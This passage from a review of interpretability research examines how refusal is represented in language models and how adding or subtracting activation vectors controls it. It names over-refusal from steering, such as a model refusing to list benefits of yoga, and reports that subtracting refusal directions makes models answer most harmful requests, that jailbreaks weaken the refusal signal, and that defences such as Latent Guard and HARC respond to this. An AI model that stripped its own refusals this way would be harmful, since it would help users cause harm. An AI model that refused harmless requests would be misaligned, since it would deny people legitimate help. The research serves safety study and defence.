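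The ranking also depends heavily on Mistral-7B, and leaving it out would put LoRA slightly ahead. On that model, full fine-tuning and LoRA lowered the score on ordinary questions from 1.88 to about 1.6, enough to put both below plain prompting overall, while editing raised the overall score from 1.57 to 1.61. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing and full fine-tuning tied at 1.54 and LoRA reached 1.63. On Llama-3-8B, all three methods were within 0.01 of each other. Mistral-7B's prompting scores also match Llama-3-8B's to two decimals on three of the five query types, which could be chance or a copying error.

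Most of editing's average gain over prompting came from Qwen2-7B, which improved by 0.24. The other three models improved by 0.04 to 0.08.

The gains on the hardest questions were modest. Going from zero to full marks on both refusal dimensions raises a reply's score by 0.44. If nothing else changed, the 0.13 rise on absent-knowledge questions would mean that about 30% of replies became refusals. The true share could well be lower, because a proper refusal should also raise the scores for accuracy and fit with the character's background.

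Still, the edit improved replies to kinds of conflict not used to compute the direction. If d′ came only from questions about other fictional worlds, as the first version suggests, it might have encoded little more than the presence of unfamiliar names. But scores also rose on false claims about the character's own story, so the direction seems to affect refusal more generally.

A direction from one model also worked in another. When Liu and colleagues applied Llama-3.1-8B's direction to Llama-3-8B, the average score was 1.53, compared with 1.52 for Llama-3-8B's own direction and 1.44 without editing. They concluded that the two models represent similar features at similar layers. A random direction of the same length would have been a useful control to show how much of the gain depends on the direction.

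### Other judges

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama-3-8B using their other judges. These were three language models (Qwen-Max, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro) and the five human readers, who graded ten questions of each type for each character.

| Judge and query type | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all types | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
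| Three other models, all types | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Human readers, all types | 1.53 | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o, absent knowledge | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Three other models, absent knowledge | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| Human readers, absent knowledge | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.02 |

All the judges rated the three methods about equally overall, and rated each above prompting alone. They disagreed about absent-knowledge questions, where editing raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.14 but didn't raise the human readers' scores, although both kinds of training did. Editing raised the human readers' scores most on role-profile conflicts, where the relevant fact is in the prompt, from 1.62 to 1.78.

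Editing helps most where the hidden states already separate the questions and least where they overlap. We would expect this if the gate opens mainly for conflicts that the model already partly detects. But the pattern isn't proof, because a weak edit applied to every question might have a similar effect.

Liu and colleagues also trained new probes on the last-layer hidden states of the modified models. In most cases, the probes distinguished conflicts with knowledge in the weights more accurately after editing than after either kind of training. They took this as a sign that editing improves the model's awareness of conflicts. But the probes could just be detecting the added vector, since adding a fixed vector to some questions and not others makes the two groups easier to tell apart, whether or not the model represents the conflict any better.

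To check whether adding the vector damaged other abilities, they used MT-Bench, a set of general conversation tasks scored out of 10. One of its eight parts covers role-play.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.88 | 7.61 | 7.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.16 | 7.37 | 7.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.09 | 6.91 | 7.69 |

Editing also had the highest role-play score in all three models. But the comparison has no unedited baseline, so it shows only that editing usually scored higher than training, and the edit could still have lowered the original models' scores. It is also unclear how often the gate opened on these tasks. If it rarely opened, the edited models' scores would be close to those of the original models.

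### How an added vector reaches the output

Scores for replies measure an edit's effect, but they don't explain how a vector added in the middle of the network changes the reply. Cheng and colleagues traced this process for safety-based refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a difference-in-means vector at a single layer, with λ = 1 and no gate, to every token of the request and the reply. This edit was simpler and much stronger than the one for role-playing models.

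Adding the vector made the models refuse nearly every request. The share of harmless requests they answered fell from at least 99% to between 0% and 3%. Subtracting the vector raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from at most 4% to between 80% and 85%.

An added vector can influence later layers in several ways. Each attention head computes attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, and a value for each token, which is the information that other tokens receive from it. The vector could change the attention scores or the values. It could also act through the MLPs, or remain in the residual stream until the final matrix turns it into scores for the next token.

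To separate these routes, Cheng and colleagues blocked them one at a time. For the attention scores, they ran the model without the vector at each step of the reply and saved the scores. They then ran it again with the vector, but forced it to use the saved scores. The table gives the average loss in the vector's effect, over harmful and harmless requests in all three models:

| What they blocked | Average loss of effect |
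|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.83% |
| All changes to attention values | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47.00% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to the MLPs | 45.17% |

The vector therefore works mostly by changing what the heads pass on and what the MLPs compute, and hardly at all by redirecting attention. The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap, with each component taking as input what the previous one added to the residual stream.

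Some algebra helps explain the result for attention. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives to token j, and let W be the matrix with which the head turns hidden states into output. Leaving aside the scaling that the model applies to hidden states first, the head's output for token i after the edit is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (hⱼ + λd) W = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ hⱼ W + λdW

The last term is just λdW because every token carries the same added vector, λd, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The scaling makes the term's size vary with the request but doesn't change its direction. Cheng and colleagues call this term, without λ, the head's steering value vector.

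The edit also changes the attention scores. Part of that change is roughly the same for every token the head can attend to, so converting the scores into weights mostly cancels it. The algebra doesn't guarantee that the rest is small, which is why the experiment with saved scores was necessary.

Steering value vectors can also show what a head contributes. Cheng and colleagues multiplied these vectors by the model's final matrix to find the words they make more likely. In Gemma 2 2B, one trained refusal vector gave meaningless fragments such as "httphttps" on its own. After passing through individual heads, it gave "prohibition" and "forbidding" from one and "malignant" from another. One head's contribution made sense only with its sign reversed, which suggests that it was removing harm-related concepts while others added them.

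The effect passes through a fairly small part of the network. Cheng and colleagues estimated how far each connection between components pushed the model toward the next token it would choose with the vector and away from the one it would choose without it. They then let the vector affect only the highest-ranked connections, and needed 8% to 11% of the connections after the edited layer to recover 85% of the effect on those choices. In the two smaller models, they also tried random sets twice as large, which recovered less than 10%. Among the most important connections for the difference-in-means vector, about half led into MLPs and under 8% into the calculation of attention scores. They didn't examine what the MLPs do with the vector, so much of the mechanism is still unexplained.

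Much of the vector is also unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues estimated how much each entry contributed, then set about 85% of the entries to zero in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen 3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B while keeping most of the effect. In Llama, pushing the model toward refusal required much more of the vector than pushing it away. When they reduced Llama's difference-in-means vector to nine of its 3,072 entries, subtracting these nine still made the model give unsafe answers to 83% of the harmful requests in one test set, compared with 87% for the full vector. But adding them no longer produced refusals, and the model answered over 95% of harmless requests.

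Removing about 40% of the entries at random did little harm, so the variance filter in the role-playing method may also do little harm if it discards a moderate number of entries. But the filter discards the entries whose differences vary the most, and those could include some of the most important ones. Cheng and colleagues didn't test removing entries this way.

A full-strength edit also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 12.8 to 17.6 in Gemma 2 2B on a general collection of documents, and by 21% and 32% in the other two models.

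Role-playing models may process the added vector somewhat differently. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and edited only one layer in each model. Their algebra also requires the vector to be added to every token. Liu and colleagues describe a single hidden state for each question, and took it from the last token when they computed the direction. If they edited only that token, the vector would affect later tokens only to the extent that attention heads attended to that token. The attention scores could then matter much more than the 9% figure suggests.

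## Is refusal one direction, several, or a curved boundary?

Researchers have described refusal as a single direction, a set of directions, and a region with a curved boundary. Adding the right vector makes a model refuse, but that doesn't show how many such vectors there are or what shape the refusal region has.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues made the best-known case for a single direction, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded hidden states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then computed the difference between the harmful and harmless means at every layer for every post-instruction token. A model with 32 layers and five of these tokens yields 160 candidate vectors. They tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusals best while changing little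 else.

Arditi and colleagues then added this vector to every token at the layer it came from while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing them. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction weakened refusals of harmful requests. They concluded that a single direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

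The experiment shows that one direction is enough to control refusal in these models, but it doesn't rule out others, because the search kept only the best candidate and considered only differences in means. The candidates came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they may partly represent harmfulness, which later experiments separate from the decision to refuse.

### Transfer to other languages

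A refusal direction computed from English prompts also works in other languages, which suggests that it encodes more than English phrases such as "I'm sorry". In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages and found that the directions computed in different languages were roughly parallel. When they added the English direction to three models, compliance with harmful requests fell to near zero in most languages. Directions from German and Thai prompts worked about as well.

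Some of these models had little room to improve. Gemma 2 9B, for example, already complied with under 8% of harmful requests in every language except Yoruba. Llama-3.1-8B is a better test, since it complied with 25% in Japanese and 29% in Korean. The reported results cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless ones the edited models refused.

Yoruba was the exception, where adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal is hard to induce in a language where the model never learned to refuse reliably.

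They also asked why models miss more refusals outside English if the direction is the same. Their answer is that harmful and harmless requests are less well separated in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for tight groups that lie far apart. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Language | Harmful requests answered before editing | Silhouette score |
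|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English does stand out, but the score is little help in explaining missed refusals in the other languages. German has the lowest score and few missed refusals, while Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the most missed refusals.

In a more direct experiment, the researchers plotted hidden states in two dimensions and found that the harmful requests models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones. When they shifted the hidden states of the answered requests by the average for refused harmful requests minus the average for answered ones, the models refused nearly all of them. This fits the idea that models fail to refuse a harmful request when its hidden state falls just short of the refusal region.

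### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied only harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. Six involve safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that treat the model as human, exceed its abilities, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and on 32 benign ones.

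In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' refusal directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reached 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, and was −0.06 for incomplete requests and XSTest. Directions from separate samples of the same category had an average cosine of over 0.95, so the small samples don't explain these differences. Subject matter might explain them. Nearly all the categories shared one pool of benign prompts, so the differences come from the prompts to be refused, which vary in topic as well as in the reason for refusing.

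Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, and tested the models on 100 prompts they should refuse and 100 they should answer. The researchers chose the prompts so that the unedited model refused half of each group. In their main comparison, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer, whichever direction the researchers added. They concluded that all the directions act as one control, which raises refusal and over-refusal together.

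But once a model refuses nearly everything, all directions are bound to look alike, so weaker edits are more informative. The paper's appendix includes weaker and stronger edits, and in five of them Gemma refused exactly 98% of the prompts it should refuse, while its over-refusal rate ranged from 65% to 88%. So the directions produce similar trade-offs, but some may cause noticeably more over-refusal than others. With the weakest edits, over-refusal was only 20% to 29%, below the 50% built into the test, which suggests that these results come from a different set of prompts.

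The directions differed more clearly in the reasons that the edited models gave. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced the reply that an AI assistant isn't capable of stealing. The direction for incomplete requests made the model say that it couldn't understand the question. They also had a language model classify the replies to 25 harmful prompts for each direction. The table shows the most common type of reply and its share:

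| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Help with crimes | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |

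In Gemma, the reason given for refusing closely matches the direction used. The other two models often revert to the safety explanation, perhaps because the prompts were harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise reports that directions for both kinds of refusal generally make models refuse more, but change the reason they give.

### A shared core and features for style

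To explain how different directions can have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

Here each f is a feature and z is how active it is; most z are 0. The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 features per layer. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered.

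Mostly the same features ranked highest in every category, and the researchers call these a shared core. Other features, such as one for requests to transcribe audio and another for demands for exact predictions of the future, ranked highly in only a few categories. They attribute the differences in style to these more specific features.

A small example shows how this could produce the cosines they found. Let c be a core feature and s₁ and s₂ two style features, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Two refusal directions might then be

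d₁ = c + s₁

d₂ = c + s₂

Suppose two refusal directions are c + s₁ and c + s₂, where c, s₁ and s₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. Their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2), or 0.5. Adding either direction moves the hidden state the same distance along c. If only c affects whether the model refuses, the two edits produce the same refusal rate, while s₁ and s₂ change the wording.

As a check, Joad and colleagues built vectors from the ten highest-ranked features in each category. Adding these vectors also raised both refusal and over-refusal in Gemma, while vectors built from randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

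The size of the core is uncertain. Joad and colleagues report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, were among the top 1,000 in all 11 categories. But they also report that the least similar pair of categories shared only 731 to 787. These counts conflict, because any feature shared by all 11 categories is also shared by every pair. The overlap is still large, since two random lists of 1,000 would share about 61. However, they took the features from the token just before the reply, when the model may have already computed the decision to refuse. The core may therefore represent that decision, and more of the differences between categories may lie earlier in the network.

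### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by training a vector instead of averaging activations. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector until adding it to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests. They also trained the vector to control refusals of harmful requests and penalised side effects on ordinary replies.

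They then trained several vectors together, so that every mixture of them would work as well. The result is a concept cone. If b₁ to b_N are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the N-dimensional cone is

{λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λᵢ ≥ 0}

without the zero vector. Every direction in the cone has to meet two conditions. Adding more of it must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it must weaken refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones. With N = 1, the cone is a single direction. With N = 2, it is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. The weights can't be negative because pushing backwards along a refusal direction would work against refusal.

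Liu and colleagues used a cone of hidden states to define the refusal region, whereas a concept cone is a set of directions in which an edit can move a hidden state.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The worst of these directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit levelled off at four dimensions. The decline was smaller in larger models, possibly because their hidden states have more room for separate directions. The hidden state has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

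The researchers trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and found that removing either one still changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter test, which counts two directions as representationally independent if removing one does not change the cosine between the other and the hidden state at any layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to passing this test, and concluded that refusal has several independent mechanisms.

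However, Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of these directions on the same targets, and they generated the target refusals by adding the difference in means to the model's activations. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

### The case for a curved boundary

A cone still consists of straight directions, but Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear. They took hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions from six small models in the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families and reduced them to a few dimensions using three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and the similar UMAP, are nonlinear.

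They then scored how well the two groups separated, from 0 for complete overlap to about −1 for compact, distant clusters. Each model's best score fell between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, between −0.60 and −0.73 with t-SNE, and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP. They took the better scores of t-SNE and UMAP, which are nonlinear methods, as evidence that refusal isn't a simple linear feature.

This doesn't follow, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they separate the groups. In the earlier example where the first number varied from 0 to 100 with the character, PCA would rank that number highest, and a one-dimensional plot would mix two groups that a straight line separates perfectly. At least one nonlinear method, t-SNE, has the opposite problem. Bergam and colleagues proved that it can make clusters look far more distinct than they are.

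A fairer test would fit a flat boundary and a curved one to the original hidden states and compare their accuracy on new prompts. In Zou and colleagues' experiment on Vicuna, a single direction identified over 90% of harmful instructions, so a curved boundary has limited room to do better on similar prompts. Hildebrandt and colleagues report no edits either, so their results don't show whether the shapes in the plots affect behaviour. They found that harmful instructions split into smaller clusters at one layer of a Qwen model, and these clusters could correspond to different kinds of harm.

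Straight edits would often work even if the boundary were curved. Suppose the model refuses when the second number is at least 1 + (first number − 3)² / 9, and an edit adds λ times the refusal direction (0, 2). A request at (3, 0) needs a second number of 1 to reach the boundary, which takes λ = 0.5. A request at (6, 0) needs a second number of 2, which takes λ = 1. The same direction works for both requests, but an edit with λ = 0.6 would move only the first across the boundary.

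*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) shows that an edit can control refusals by rotating the hidden state instead of adding a vector. The training never uses the refusal direction. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rotated states ended up far from that direction, yet the method still controlled refusals. The paper does not conclude that refusal involves more than one direction. That conclusion would require comparing the method with a rotation forced toward the refusal direction, to see what is lost.

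### One vector, four tasks

All the methods that add a vector rely on some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in hidden-state space. The hypothesis usually also includes the claims that a larger multiple of a vector represents more of its concept and that the sum of two vectors combines their concepts.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives counterexamples to both. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Using a larger multiple of this vector changes the behaviour instead of strengthening it. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

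One objection is that such vectors are unnatural. Hidden states have thousands of entries, so training to find a strange vector may well succeed, even if the model never uses anything like it. Hewitt sees no reason to consider differences in means or autoencoder features more natural. An average of points in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and trained vectors usually steer better with less damage to the text. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that this may be possible.

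The reply works well for editing, where people want whichever vectors perform best, including trained ones. It is less convincing as a claim about how models normally represent refusal. Hewitt grants that some directions may behave linearly, and his examples don't show how often ordinary refusal vectors behave nonlinearly.

Some of Joad and colleagues' results suggest that adding too much of a refusal vector can make a model refuse less. When they added a vector made from the features for incomplete requests to Llama at strengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the model refused 97%, 92% and 77% of harmful prompts, respectively. Refusals most likely fell because the model's text began to break down.

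### Which disagreements are real

Much of the dispute over the number of directions confuses how many are *enough* to control refusal with how many *exist*. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) focus on how many are enough in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that together can reliably induce and suppress a behaviour, so that further directions add little. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they used three methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions. For safety-based refusals, one direction did nearly as well as five, and directions from different methods worked about equally well.

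Both can be true, because finding several refusal directions, or even a cone of them, doesn't rule out a single flat boundary. The probe in the two-dimensional example has a flat boundary and weights (0, 4). Adding either (1, 1) or (−1, 1) raises its score by 4, so the two vectors cross the boundary equally fast even though they are at right angles. In a space with more dimensions, five vectors at right angles to one another could all raise the score equally, and any mixture of them with positive weights would raise it too.

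Researchers disagree about whether the directions work through separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues say they do, based on their independence test. But that test measures how strongly each direction appears in the hidden state, and two directions could pass it and still feed into the same decision later in the network. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors with cosines as low as 0.10 acted through largely the same connections, although they hadn't selected those vectors for independence. The obvious next experiment would be to trace the connections for directions that pass the independence test.

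Researchers also disagree about whether the choice of direction matters. Joad and colleagues found nearly the same trade-off for every direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that models refused more harmful requests with trained directions than with the difference in means, at any given level of over-refusal on XSTest. These results are compatible if directions found by averaging give similar trade-offs for different kinds of refusal, and training can improve on all of them.

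It is less clear whether a single direction controls refusals outside safety. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also studied refusals caused by an instruction to refuse every request, and found that even five directions couldn't control them reliably. They concluded that these refusals have a more complex geometry. But the instruction was still in the prompt during the test, so the edit had to overcome ordinary instruction-following as well as refusal. They also computed these directions from hidden states at the end of a finished reply, but used hidden states at the end of the prompt for the safety directions. The difference in method could explain some of the difference in results.

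The answer may also depend on how developers train a model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that the refusal directions in a model resemble the changes that refusal training makes to its hidden states. If the refusals in the training data begin in more varied ways, the geometry can spread over more dimensions. A single dominant direction might therefore partly reflect thousands of training examples that began with much the same apology.

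### What each view predicts for a new edit

Suppose a researcher has a new vector and wants to know whether adding it will cause refusals. The views lead to different expectations:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Single direction | Only the vector's component along the refusal direction matters. A vector at right angles to it has no effect. |
| Shared core and style features | The component along the core determines how often the model refuses. The rest changes the reasons it gives. |
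| Concept cone | Any mixture of the cone's directions with positive weights causes refusals. |
| Curved boundary | Two requests equally far along the refusal direction may need different editing strengths. |
| No reliance on linearity | Success at one strength says little about other strengths, and the effects of two vectors say little about their sum. |

Wollschläger and colleagues found a vector that affects refusal even though it is orthogonal to the difference in means. The strict single-direction prediction therefore fails if the difference in means is the refusal direction. A weaker version is still possible, in which some other direction, closer to what later layers read, determines the effect of both vectors.

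A researcher could easily test the prediction for a curved boundary by raising λ in small steps for each request and recording the value at which the model first refuses. If the boundary at the edited layer were flat, the λ required would depend only on the request's score on a linear probe for that boundary. If requests with the same score needed very different values of λ, either the boundary would be curved or the probe would be measuring the wrong direction. Repeating the test with a second vector would help distinguish these explanations. With a flat boundary, a request that needs twice as much of the first vector as another request also needs twice as much of the second.

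## Recognising a reason to refuse and deciding to refuse

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. An edit that fixes one of these failures may not fix the other, so it matters whether a refusal direction represents the harmfulness of a request or the model's inclination to refuse it. Most published refusal directions could represent either, because researchers compute them by comparing harmful prompts, which models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which they usually answer.

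### How comparing prompts mixes the two

Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, one for how harmful the request seems and one for how strongly the model leans toward refusing. Sorting prompts by both harmfulness and response might give these averages:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Harmless prompts | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

Chat models refuse most plainly harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. With harmfulness and refusal as the two coordinates, comparing harmful with harmless prompts therefore mostly means subtracting (0, 0) from (2, 2). The resulting direction, (2, 2), contains as much harmfulness as refusal, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't change that.

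The model's mistakes make it possible to separate harmfulness from refusal. Among harmful prompts, refused minus answered gives (0, 2), which is pure refusal. Among answered prompts, harmful minus harmless gives (2, 0), which is pure harmfulness. Sorting prompts only by the model's response does not fully separate them. If 90% of the refused prompts are harmful and 10% of the answered ones are, the difference is (1.6, 2), which still contains a lot of harmfulness.

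Mixed directions are still in use. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, calls the difference between harmful and harmless prompts the refusal direction and scores a prompt's harmfulness by its position along that direction. In the example, a harmful request that the model answers and a harmless request that it refuses would both score 1.41, although a defence should refuse the first and answer the second.

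### Reading the two at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the models' mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. It reads hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template tokens. The full instruction is available at both tokens, so any difference between them reflects what the model computes in between.

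The researchers sorted requests without jailbreaks into the four groups in the table above. They defined one cluster from the harmful prompts that the model refused and another from the harmless prompts that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless prompts that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last token of the prompt, the mistakes were closer to the cluster of prompts that had received the same response.

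Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the second result. The model might simply misclassify some prompts, so that the final token still encodes harmfulness, but incorrectly. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also provides some conflicting evidence, finding that mistaken refusals overlap with answered prompts along the usual refusal direction.

To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions had different effects.

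They therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, in which a model has to use opposite words to report harm and to refuse. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Unedited models replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of a request, and that the refusal direction mostly triggers the wording of a refusal.

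The evidence for the harmfulness direction is stronger than the evidence for the refusal direction. "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction could push the model toward "No" regardless of whether it judges the request harmful. An example in the researchers' slides suggests that this happens. When the user wants to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changes the correct "Certainly" to "No". In an online discussion of the paper, a reader noted that replying "No" differs from declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the direction may work in this shallower way. Asking the model to reply "A" or "B" would remove the overlap between correct answers and refusal words.

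Later results only partly support the test. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a repeat that matched the vectors' lengths and included a random direction as a control.

The low cosine is also hard to interpret because the two directions come from different tokens. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal directions from different tokens, but 0.98 after standardising the hidden states and taking both directions from the last instruction token. The paper notes that overlapping prompts made the 0.98 nearly inevitable. Still, the 0.16 could partly reflect a general difference between the two tokens. Computing a direction for an unrelated property,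 such as the language of the request, at both tokens would show how much the position matters.

The harm signal is useful even if it is less separate from the refusal signal than it first appeared. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal much more than the harm signal, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes the harm signal. They used the harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On persuasive rewordings of harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

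### From a harm signal to a refusal

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, some part of the network has to turn one into the other. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for it in 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the chat model that developers had made from it. They examined what each attention part and each MLP adds to the residual stream. A probe measured how well each addition distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. To measure refusal, they used the final matrix to turn hidden states into scores for the next token, and calculated

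R(h) = log Σ exp(scores of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance tokens)

They then compared how much each addition raised R on harmful and harmless prompts.

On average across layers, attention's additions distinguished harmful prompts better than the MLPs' additions in all 36 models, especially in early layers. The MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 chat models. Chat training didn't consistently make harmful prompts easier to distinguish, but it strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal in every pair of base and chat models. The median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. So the base models could already distinguish harmful prompts, and chat training mainly taught them to refuse those prompts.

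The measure may exaggerate how late this happens, because the final matrix is designed for the last layer and can give misleading results for earlier ones. A similar problem affects the results for six reasoning models. Harmfulness stayed readable throughout the chain of thought, while the MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed low until the answer began. But R depends on words such as those that open a refusal, which a model is unlikely to write in the middle of its reasoning, so R could be low there even if the model has already decided to refuse.

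Refusal also depends on different information in different models. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden states between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping only 16 directions related to morality reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgement, but 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping a single harmfulness direction reproduced slightly more of the effect on refusal, 33%. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and on information outside the moral directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for OLMo's difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

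### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which uses fine-tuning instead of activation editing to make a harm signal lead to refusal more reliably.

In Llama-3.1-8B, one kind of jailbreak left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, another hid the harm, and requests disguised as code produced little of either signal. Once the model was writing a harmful reply, the harm signal usually returned, but too late to prevent the reply. HARC therefore trains the model on hidden states from both the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply.

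For the prompt, let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction. Let p_ref be the cosine between the hidden state at the last template token and the refusal direction. The losses are

harmful prompts: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

harmless prompts: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

where m is 0.5. If a harmful prompt has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, its loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. Nothing in the formula links the two cosines directly. They rise together because the same prompts have to score highly on both.

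The full objective adds a matching loss for the reply and two other terms:

total = prompt loss + reply loss + 10 × (change in predictions on harmless prompts) + (error in predicting written refusals)

The heavily weighted third term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. The last term is conventional refusal training.

The table compares HARC with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts. The jailbreak column averages four attacks, and the ability column averages five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation. XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal.

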